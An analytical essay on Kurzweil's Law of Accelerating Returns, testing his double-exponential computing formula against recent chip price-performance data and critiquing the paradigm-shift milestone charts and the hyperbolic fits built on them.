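In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and claimed that both speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. He concluded that the speed and cost-effectiveness of any such process grow exponentially.

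Kurzweil added a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving computing as it becomes cheaper and more useful, and this raises the growth rate itself. This is why he claimed that computing grows double exponentially.

Kurzweil accepted that any single method, or paradigm, follows an S-curve that eventually flattens. He argued that when one method nears its limit, engineers turn to another, and the successive S-curves add up to one continuing exponential. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019, when their features would be only a few atoms wide. Three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, would then replace flat chips.

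Critics of exponential forecasts often cite rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replied that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are practically unlimited. One is the order it has already built up, such as design software. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He thought matter and energy would eventually set a limit, but not in this century. But computers also need factories, electricity and buyers, which can run short long before matter does.

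Another weakness of the argument from successive S-curves is that it doesn't predict when each replacement will arrive. A new method might be ready just as the old one fades, or twenty years later. Defenders of the law can therefore explain a slow stretch as the end of a paradigm and wait for the next one. Testing the law requires numerical predictions, which Kurzweil provided.

### Forty-nine machines and five paradigms

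His main exhibit was a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The vertical axis, on a log scale, shows how many calculations per second each machine delivered for $1,000 in constant dollars. Kurzweil divided the machines into five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, like those in the 1890 US census
- relay machines, like those of wartime codebreakers
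- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election
- machines built from separate transistors, which guided early space launches
- computers built from integrated circuits, the only ones to which Moore's law applies

The dots rise through all five groups without an obvious break. Kurzweil noticed that they also bend upwards, and from this he claimed that the doubling time had shrunk from three years to one.

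The chart's best evidence is the continuity of the trend. Price-performance was improving quickly for decades before anyone made a chip, so the end of Moore's law need not end the improvement. The evidence for the curve's upward bend is weaker because it depends heavily on the oldest machines. A census tabulator and a personal computer do such different work that comparing them in "calculations per second" takes a good deal of judgement. The chart also covers only five paradigms, so any prediction of a fifth transition is based on just four earlier ones.

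### The equations behind the double exponential

Kurzweil gave the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. V stands for the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and W for "world knowledge" about designing and building computers. Kurzweil assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumed that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to speed:

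dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself:

W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t)

This result depends mostly on the second assumption, which requires every doubling of computing speed to double the pace of discovery, however much people already know. If computers instead had to become four times as fast to double the pace of discovery, knowledge would grow roughly as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Kurzweil did not measure W, so he had no direct evidence that the assumption holds.

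Kurzweil called the first assumption conservative because inventions often multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it.

To get the second exponential, Kurzweil brought in N, the resources that people devote to computation, and let it grow exponentially:

N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)

The growth of knowledge now depends on spending as well as speed:

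dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ · exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t))

At every moment, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N. Without growing budgets the model falls back to an ordinary exponential, so the acceleration comes entirely from money. (In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil had made a slip at this step. His formula there has an exponent that grows as the square of time, which is slower than a double exponential.)

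The equations leave out part of the law as he put it in words. In words, spending rises because computing improves. In the equations, it rises on a timetable of its own. Connecting the two changes the result completely. If N grows as any positive power of V, then dW/dt grows as W raised to a power above 1, and Kurzweil showed in the same appendix where that leads. The equation

dW/dt = W^a

with a greater than 1 has the solution

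W = W₀ / (T − t)^(1/(a − 1))

which becomes infinite at the date T. With a equal to 2, it is the hyperbola of von Foerster's population equation and, in its last stages, of Solomonoff's model.

Kurzweil rejected this version because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data matched a double exponential. The first reason shows only that the equation must fail before T, and finite matter would eventually stop a double exponential too. His case therefore depends on the data and on the assumption that progress in computing does not drive spending on it.

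He also offered a second derivation, which replaces money with a network effect:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too generous, because doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to each user, and he preferred n log n. A W² term would produce a singularity, while W ln W grows just slowly enough to avoid one. The solution is again a double exponential. (The appendix gives exp(e^t), which strictly solves the equation without the lone W, but the shape is the same.) Kurzweil picked the term because it reproduces the curve he already had, and did not show independently that knowledge about computers behaves like the value of a network.

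### The fitted formula

The appendix also contains a formula that anyone can check. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. For 1900, this ratio is raised to the power 0, which gives 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11 = −5 and $1,000 buys about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations a second. For 2026, 3.4 to the power 1.26 is 4.674. Multiplying by 6 gives 28.04, and subtracting 11 leaves 17.04, so S is about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

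| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.91 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.88 |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.77 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.66 |

Most of the forecast for this century comes from the double exponential's rising growth rate. A plain exponential that matches the formula in 1900 and 2000 doubles every 2.1 years and gives 1.4 × 10¹³ for 2026. The double exponential gives about 8,000 times as much.

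The fit also conflicts with Kurzweil's explanation for it. In his spending model, the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2% a year, so spending on computation should double only every 57 years. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that he expected yearly spending to rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. In his model, that tenfold rise cuts the doubling time to a tenth, from about 14 months in 2005 to six weeks in 2030, whereas the formula gives ten months for 2030. Either spending affects progress much less than it does in his model, or further progress costs more as computers improve, which the model leaves out.

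### The forecast against real chips

Any comparison with real chips depends on the precision of their arithmetic, meaning the number of bits (binary digits) they use for each number. Calculations with 8-bit numbers are less precise than those with 32-bit numbers but much faster on a suitable chip. AI developers have moved towards low precision because neural networks still work well with it.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the width of its numbers in bits. It then divides the total for all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. One constant 2025 dollar bought an average of about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. Google's TPU v6e was the best value, at 3.6 × 10¹².

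Dividing these figures by the number of bits and multiplying by 1,000 makes them comparable with the formula's results. For the last quarter of 2025, the formula gives 1.0 × 10¹⁷.

| Bits per number | Average chip, per $1,000 | Formula ÷ average | TPU v6e, per $1,000 | Formula ÷ v6e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 2,300 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 890 |
| 16 | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 1,100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 440 |
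| 8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 570 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 220 |
| 4 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 290 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 110 |

These rows are approximate because the conversion assumes that halving the bit width doubles the speed, which is true only for formats the chip supports. At 8 bits, the forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 600 for the average chip and more than 200 for the best. The average chip of late 2025 matched the formula's forecast for mid-2017. It was still about 13 times better than the plain exponential, so on a log scale, actual progress fell between the exponential's straight line and the formula's curve, closer to the line.

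If Kurzweil's $1,000 is in dollars of about the year 2000, that is nearly $1,900 today, and the gap at 8 bits shrinks to a factor of about 300. Other details of the comparison make the chips look better. Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip module, while Kurzweil's chart shows working computers, and it uses peak speeds that real programs seldom reach. It also prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so an outside buyer would probably get less computing per dollar than the v6e column suggests.

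The growth rate is a better test than the level, because most of these problems affect early and late chips alike. Epoch AI finds that price-performance grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). The formula predicts a doubling about every 0.9 years over the same period. It predicts an 8.5-fold improvement between the first and last quarters of the series, but the actual improvement was 2.5-fold.

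Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as companies switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But a comparison over a longer period gives the same pace. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was at launch in 2016, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years. The formula gives a nearly 800-fold improvement from 2016 to 2025.

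Graphics cards roughly matched Kurzweil's formula in 2008 but were far behind it by 2022. In *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, Ponce charted the best available card at each date from 2008, using Epoch AI's figures in 2024 dollars. In 2008, Nvidia's GTX 280 delivered roughly 5 × 10¹¹ calculations per second for $1,000. The formula gives 3 × 10¹¹ for that year, so three years after the book came out the forecast was, if anything, slightly low. By 2022 the best card offered a little over 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, while the formula gave 5 × 10¹⁵. Cards had improved a hundredfold since 2008, compared with the 16,000-fold rise the formula predicted. The card figures are peak rates for 32-bit arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts the same measure, cautions that AI training now mostly uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

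Kurzweil had a possible defence here. In 2001 he noted that his figures for 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations needed for connections in a neural network, which he expected to cost no more than a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. Dividing the formula by 100 to allow for this gives 5 × 10¹³ for 2022, which matches the best graphics card almost exactly. But the same division makes the forecast for 2008 about 160 times too low. The allowance lowers the whole curve but doesn't correct its slope, which was wrong. It would also count the saving twice for the AI chips of 2025, because their 8-bit arithmetic is already close to the simple kind Kurzweil had in mind.

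Some measures do show chips improving at Kurzweil's pace. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that the speed of Nvidia's AI chips doubles in little more than a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that this estimate compares 16-bit arithmetic on older chips with 4-bit arithmetic on newer ones, which makes it nearly twice as high as the paper's own. Engineers can't keep gaining speed this way for long, because numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.3 years for graphics processors at 16 bits, and every 2.95 years for the top models.

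The slowdown extends beyond AI chips. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation, including cloud services and new types of chip, had kept falling fast but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. By then, Kurzweil's formula implied doublings in under a year.

Pricing may be part of the explanation, along with engineering. Nvidia took most of the spending in Epoch AI's series and earns high margins, so some of the gain from its better chips went to Nvidia instead of its customers. Either cause is a problem for a law about price-performance. Heavy demand for computing can raise prices as well as speed up invention, but Kurzweil's second feedback loop includes only the faster invention.

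The sixth paradigm hasn't arrived on schedule either. Kurzweil expected silicon integrated circuits to give way by 2019, but the chips in Epoch AI's series are still silicon integrated circuits. A believer in the law could take this as the flat end of an S-curve, with a steep section still to come. But to catch up with the formula, the new technology would have to make up a several-hundredfold shortfall and then keep doubling in less than a year.

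### How the 2024 book redrew the chart

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) includes a new version of the chart that begins in 1939 instead of 1900. It shows the best price-performance achieved up to 2023, in computations per second per constant 2023 dollar. Kurzweil left out the older electromechanical machines to make the rest easier to compare, but wrote that approximate figures for them extend the trend back to at least the 1880s.

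Kurzweil describes the new line as "roughly straight" on its log scale, with a doubling about every sixteen months, so it shows an ordinary exponential. The 2024 introduction presents the trend without the upward bend that had been the surprise of the 2001 chart and the reason for the second half of the appendix. Leaving out the slow early machines removes much of the evidence for a bend, and slower growth in recent years weakens it further.

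Kurzweil's own figures also fall short of his forecast. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had eighteen years earlier, when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. That is one doubling every sixteen months. The 2005 formula gives a 220,000-fold improvement over the same period, about twenty times as much. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

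The book's figures for the best machines still show a slight acceleration in price-performance. Kurzweil put the improvement since 1959 at about 1.6 trillion-fold. If both of his figures end with the same machine, price-performance doubled about every 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and every 16 months after that. His formula gives average doubling times of about 18 and 12 months for the two periods. The acceleration was therefore smaller than he had predicted, and the broader measures of Epoch AI and of Coyle and Hampton show no comparable acceleration.

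Kurzweil also wrote that in the early 2020s the world "entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". An exponential curve has no such part, and the point where it seems to turn upwards on a linear graph depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

### From calculations to brains

Like Moravec, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn the curve into dates. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶. He thought this was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, but that simulating the behaviour of every connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

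The formula then gives the following dates:

- one human brain for $1,000 around 2023
- one human brain for one cent around 2037
- all human brains, which Kurzweil rounded to ten billion, for $1,000 around 2049

Kurzweil printed the same three dates in 2001 and 2005, even though he had halved the brain estimate in between. On a curve this steep, a factor of two shifts a date by less than a year, and even the thousandfold higher estimate only moves the first date from 2023 to 2031. Kurzweil relied on this to dismiss disagreements about the brain, but the shifts are this small only if the doublings come as fast as he expected. At one doubling every 1.7 years, a factor of 1,000 delays a date by about 17 years.

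The first date has passed. In 2025, measured at 8 bits, $1,000 spent on the best chip bought about a twentieth of the computing power Kurzweil attributed to the brain, and $1,000 spent on the average chip bought about a fiftieth. If the pace since 2023 continues, the best chips will reach his figure of 10¹⁶ around 2033 and the average around 2036. By Moravec's lower estimate of 10¹⁴, however, $1,000 already buys a brain's worth of computing, in the decade he named. The supercomputer forecast also did well. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expected the largest machines to reach 10¹⁶ around the end of the 2000s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

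His forecasts for cheap hardware varied more than the formula suggests. In the same questions and answers, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020, three years earlier than in the appendix. He also expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of about a thousand human brains by 2030, or 10¹⁹ calculations a second. The formula gives 3 × 10¹⁸ for that year, and the main text of the book uses 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s. His forecasts for around 2030, all made in the same year, therefore differed by up to a factor of 100.

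### 2045 and 2029

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from the main text and takes only a few multiplications. AI Impacts lays them out with page numbers:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines will therefore perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, as many as all living human brains.
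3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
4. Change on this scale will amount to a singularity.

The mid-2040s figure is ahead of Kurzweil's own formula, which gives only 2.4 × 10²⁴ in 2045 and does not reach 10²⁶ until 2049. The choice of a billion is a more serious problem, because AI Impacts could find no reason why computing power equal to all of humanity's would not bring about a singularity but a billion times as much would. A billion might serve as an upper limit, by which point something drastic should already have happened. AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil counted the computers built each year instead of all those in use, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

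The early-2030s condition could still be met if spending rises well above Kurzweil's $1 trillion. According to Epoch AI's table, companies spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. Converted to 8-bit arithmetic, those chips can perform about 3 × 10²² operations a second at peak. By Kurzweil's estimate, that equals roughly three million brains, and his condition requires ten billion. But the chips' combined capacity was about three times that of the chips bought in 2024, because spending rose by more than 60% and price-performance nearly doubled. If that capacity kept tripling every year, the AI chips sold in about 2032 would match all human brains, and companies would by then be spending around $6 trillion a year. If spending were $1 trillion instead, and price-performance improved at Epoch AI's growth rate, it would take until the early 2040s.

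More spending cannot so easily achieve the last step, which depends on getting 10²⁶ calculations a second for $1,000. Reaching that from the best chip of 2025 would take about 38 more doublings. At the pace in Kurzweil's 2024 book, one doubling every sixteen months, this would take until the 2070s. In that book he kept the date of 2045 but described it as when people, connected to computers in the cloud, will have extended their minds many millions of times. He also stressed that "singularity" is a metaphor and that nothing will become infinite.

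Kurzweil's forecast about intelligence is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges exchange written messages with a person and a computer and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil has held to the date since 1999, and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under rules stricter than most versions of the test.

A hardware curve alone cannot produce such a date. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2001, calling sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come from copying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and by 2005 researchers had simulated a couple of dozen brain regions, so he thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years to combine the hardware and software, which brought him to the end of the 2020s.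 AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil had shown brain research to be fast but had never compared its timeline with the hardware's, so he had no grounds for expecting both to be ready at the same time.

Neither prediction behind Kurzweil's 2029 date came true as he described it. A brain's worth of computing did not cost $1,000 by 2020 or 2023, and the engineers who built GPT-4 and Gemini trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text instead of copying a scanned brain. Like Moravec, Kurzweil had tied his date to a $1,000 machine, but AI companies built their systems before one existed.

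Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up far better than the curve. In his 2024 book, he cited a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast put human-level machine intelligence around 2060. The consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus was between the 2040s and 2050s while he was writing his early drafts, but it reached 2029 by May 2022 and at times fell as low as 2026. He remarked that this put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

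## The paradigm-shift charts and the dispute over how they were drawn

Computing was one of Kurzweil's examples of accelerating returns. He also argued that evolution as a whole speeds up, from the first cells to the personal computer, and his evidence was a set of charts of paradigm shifts. He used that term for major new methods or stages in evolution and technology.

### What the charts measure

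Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, began the set with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It has just over twenty points for events such as the origin of life, the first reptiles, the first primates, spoken language, agriculture, printing and the telephone. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event. Both axes are logarithmic. The origin of life is at one end, nearly four billion years ago and two billion years before the next event. The personal computer is at the other end, 14 years before the World Wide Web. The points between them lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as proof of continual acceleration.

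*Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on the book's website, lists the sources for the dates. Kurzweil used papers on fossils and genetics for the biological events, and works such as a pictorial history of wheels and the Computer History Museum's timeline for the inventions. These references support the dates but give no rule for what counts as an event.

Kurzweil wrote that the line did not depend on his own selection. To show this, he plotted fifteen lists of key events on one chart, and they formed a thicker line with the same slope. Thirteen of the lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis had first tried 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice might be biased, so he collected lists from elsewhere, including Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", the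 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He added a list of his own because the others neglected the twentieth century. The lists contained 302 dates in total, which he grouped into 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil plotted those milestones on a third chart.

Modis wanted to measure complexity, which has no agreed unit. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and then assumed that all his milestones were equally important. If I is that importance and ΔT is the gap, the added complexity is

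ΔC = I / ΔT

Under this definition, complexity is just the inverse of the gap. Kurzweil wrote that his charts showed order and complexity growing, but they contain only dates and the intervals between them.

### A straight line in any year

The main objection is that the method of listing events can produce the straight line by itself, for example if somebody picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago.

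| Years before the chart is drawn | Years to next event | Log of first column | Log of second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 900,000,000 | 9 | 8.95 |
| 100,000,000 | 90,000,000 | 8 | 7.95 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 7 | 6.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 6 | 5.95 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4 | 3.95 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 3 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 90 | 2 | 1.95 |

Every gap is nine-tenths of the event's age, so the points form a perfectly straight line on a log-log chart, whatever the events are. The year in which the list is made does not matter either, so someone counting back from 1750 would get the same table and the same line.

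If the list of events stays the same as time passes, the points stop forming a straight line. Suppose an event happened 100 years ago and the next one came 90 years after it. A century from now, the first event will be 200 years old, but the gap will still be 90 years. Its point will fall well below the line, so the recent end of the chart will bend. To straighten it, the next compiler will have to add events from the new century and merge or drop some from the old one.

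People who write timelines routinely list more events for recent periods than for older ones. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, gives the example of someone in 1600 who would have listed as many momentous events for the previous century as people now list for the twentieth, whereas a modern compiler reduces that century to "the Reformation". The post shows algebraically that when events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, the gap at each event is proportional to the event's age. A straight-line fit of gap against age accounted for about 70% of the variation in Modis's data.

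The chart would show gaps shrinking toward the present even if its compilers did not favor recent events. The gap between an event and the next one cannot be longer than the event's age, because the next event cannot lie in the future. An event from 50 years ago can therefore have a gap of at most 50 years. Short gaps are also missing from the remote past, because geologists cannot separate two events that happened ten years apart a billion years ago.

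The acceleration may still be real. The same blogger suspected that population growth explained most of the speed-up in recorded history. But Kurzweil's chart would look much the same whether history had accelerated a lot or only a little.

### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's reply

The journalist Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil about the future of AI, but in *The Singularity* (2005), a post for the *Washington Monthly*, he complained that the chart "cheats" because it stops about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions as important as the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

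Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, took this further in an essay published on his website, The Technium, and in Veneer Magazine. He wrote that the singularity "is always 'near,' has always been 'near,' and will always be 'near,'" and argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in the 1700s and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

Kurzweil replied to Drum that a log-log plot cannot extend into the future, because its time axis counts years before the present, and that the line was meant only to show past acceleration. In his reply to Kelly, he called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and even then must check that nothing will saturate.

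He was right that the line cannot supply a forecast. Its axis counts years before the present and approaches zero without reaching it, so it cannot show future dates. But Drum extended the line only to a month before he wrote, so it could be checked against what had already happened or failed to happen. If the line described the real pace of invention, it should have held from 1975 to 2005 as well as before. Either the pattern broke down in those thirty years, or the line never measured the pace of invention.

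Kurzweil's reply also didn't answer the objection about selection. He said that the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past, but the table above produces the same line from events chosen by their age alone. Declining to extend the line into the future doesn't strengthen the evidence for past acceleration. The chart's title doesn't support his reply either, since a countdown is a forecast, and the zero on this chart is always the day of publication.

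Kurzweil's better answer to Kelly's claim that the singularity is "always near" was that exponential growth looks the same at every point, but its effects depend on the level it has reached. Few people noticed when the early internet doubled from 10,000 machines to 20,000, but everyone noticed when it doubled from 10 million to 20 million. This argument works for computing power, which has a level that people can compare with a brain, but not for the milestone charts, which show only the gaps between events.

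Kurzweil pointed to a chart that he considered safe to extend, which shows how long inventions such as the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use. It has a linear time axis, and its dates are easier to check than the date of spoken language. But it still has a milder form of the same bias. An invention that is 15 years old can appear on the chart only if it reached mass use in under 15 years, while slow inventions from the nineteenth century have had time to qualify.

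The log-log chart also does not support a figure that Kurzweil used for forecasting. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. But on a straight line of this slope, the rate has no fixed doubling time. The gap between paradigm shifts halves between 1,000 and 500 years ago, which takes 500 years, and halves again between 20 and 10 years ago, which takes ten. Anyone who looks about 20 years back will find a doubling time of about a decade, whatever year they look from.

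### What fifteen lists add

Kurzweil's strongest defence was that fifteen lists gave the same line. If the line had come from one person's taste in choosing events, other people's lists should have given a different one. But the lists are not fully independent. Two of the fifteen are by Modis, who acknowledged that the other twelve in his collection had influenced his own list to some extent. He also assigned the precise dates for the events in Sagan's, Boyer's and the museum's lists.

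Sagan's list shows most clearly how a compiler's timeline shapes the result. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, so that a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Between 620 million and 41 million years ago, his events are roughly 40 million years apart, or one for each day in late December. In the last 5,000 years, they are roughly 500 years apart, or one for each second. There is no acceleration within either stretch, and the gaps shrink where Sagan switches from days to smaller units. Modis saw that the calendar seemed to be driving Sagan's choices, but treated this as a flaw in one source. Yet he sorted all 302 dates into time buckets that grew logarithmically with age, and chose their sizes so that each would catch one cluster. This makes the canonical milestones more evenly spaced on a log scale than those in the source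 lists.

Several of the lists also stop long before the present. The museum's ends with Columbus. The *Britannica*'s goes straight from the advent of modern humans, 100,000 years ago, to "Present", and a University of Arizona timeline jumps from early humans, two million years ago, to "Us". When a list ends this way, the gap between its last real event and the present equals that event's age, so the point lands exactly on the diagonal. The point appears to support the trend, but it only reflects where the list stops.

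The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to the choice of events in Kurzweil's own chart. On the blog *Pharyngula*, Myers pointed out that the chart counts divisions such as mammals and primates on the way to humans, but the ancestry of cows has similar divisions. By the chart's logic, the ancestors of cows advanced toward the singularity as fast as ours did for billions of years. The chart follows a single branch of life through primates, apes, the human family, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*, and divides it more finely as it gets closer to modern humans.

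Even on that one branch, compilers can merge or split events as they like. Modis's fifth canonical milestone combines the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which his sources spread over about 200 million years, while three separate milestones fall within the twentieth century. The dates can also vary widely. Modis's canonical list puts the emergence of *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and the taming of fire at 325,000 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reverses the order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000.

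Kurzweil deliberately plotted biological and technological events on the same chart, and a smooth line through both is meant to show that a single process drives them. But the gap between reptiles and mammals depends on mutation and natural selection, while the gap between the telephone and the computer depends on engineers, money and wars. A trend common to both would be remarkable if the intervals were real measurements. If compilers choose events that are spaced further apart the older they are, the line will be smooth even without a common cause.

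The starting point also matters. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that development in the universe slowed for a few billion years before it accelerated on Earth. Physicists usually date the early universe by time since the Big Bang, on a logarithmic timeline with many events in the first second. Events spaced evenly on that timeline are separated by increasingly long periods.

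### Panov's and Korotayev's hyperbola

Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, had meanwhile plotted a similar list on different axes. In November 2003 he presented a series of "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of about 1950. He plotted the number of revolutions per year, which is the reciprocal of the gap between them, against calendar time. Unlike Kurzweil's axes, these can show a trend converging on a date other than the one on which the chart was drawn.

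Andrey Korotayev, a Russian researcher who models long-run history, applied this method to both lists. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, looked for the end date that made a hyperbola fit best. For Modis's canonical milestones the result was

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in Roman times and about one per century around 1830. It fits with an R² of 0.999, meaning that the curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation. Panov's list gave almost the same curve, with a constant of 1.886, an end date of 2027 and an equally close fit.

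Korotayev used this to correct Kurzweil's description of the acceleration as exponential. An exponential fits these points badly, and a straight line of this slope on the log-log chart indicates a hyperbola. Modis's own calculation also implies a hyperbola. He fitted an exponential to the milestones by their number in the sequence instead of by date, so that each gap was a little under half the previous one. Gaps that shrink like this add up to a finite total, and he calculated that all the change that can ever happen would have to happen by 2026. He thought this absurd and preferred an S-curve.

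Korotayev knew about the selection problem, had many complaints about the lists, and had doubted the whole exercise. He was persuaded because Panov and Modis had worked without knowing of each other, from entirely different sources, and produced nearly the same equation. Panov had relied mostly on Russian books, and the two lists have little in common for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev was also struck that both end dates nearly matched the one in von Foerster's equation for population.

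The agreement is much less surprising than it looks, because even spacing by age produces this equation automatically. Suppose each event is r times as old as the next. The gap after an event of age x is then x(1 − 1/r), and the rate is

y = (r / (r − 1)) / x

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1. In the table above, r is 10, so the rate is 1.11/x and the fit is perfect. The constant hardly depends on the list either. It is 2.25 if each event is 1.8 times as old as the next, and 1.5 if each is three times as old. Anyone who covers several billion years with 20 to 30 evenly spaced events, whether writing in Russian or English, will get a constant near that range.

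The very high R² is also easy to get when the rates span more than eight orders of magnitude. The formula can miss individual gaps by a wide margin without lowering R² much. For instance, it gives 1.1 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while Modis's dates give 1.6 million. By a rough calculation, even events scattered at random along a logarithmic timeline of this length would typically reach an R² of about 0.96.

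Korotayev's method does estimate the end date instead of assuming it, but only the last few milestones have much influence on the result. For an event 10,000 years ago, moving the end date by 30 years changes the interval between the two by only 0.3%. The estimate of 2029 therefore depends mainly on how Modis dated and grouped the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution, modern physics, the transistor and the internet. Small changes in method can shift the estimate by decades. Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004, and Korotayev reports that Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from a similar series. All these dates fall within about thirty years of when the researchers were writing, as one would expect from a timeline that counts back from the present.

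Plotting the rate against calendar time therefore clears up the confusion about axes and shows which curve the points follow, but it does not solve the selection problem. Korotayev took the curve's end date, 2029, as a sign that the acceleration was about to give way to a long slowdown, or already had, and not as a forecast of infinite progress. His reason was that world population had already stopped following its own hyperbola.

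His hyperbolic formula can still be compared with later events. Starting from the internet milestone in 1995, it predicts others in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with the expected gap down to a year by December 2026. An enthusiast could match the first three dates to the success of neural networks at recognising images, the language model GPT-3 and the first models trained to reason step by step, which would put the formula still on schedule in 2024. In an update to the 2002 paper, Modis, who expects change to slow, found no milestones in 2008, 2015 or 2018, when the exponential version predicted them. His 2026 list combines artificial intelligence, big data and social media into a single milestone, dated 2023, and he expects the next around 2050. By that list, the hyperbolic formula had already failed by 2024.

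## Why critics called the singularity pseudo-scientific, 2000 to 2017

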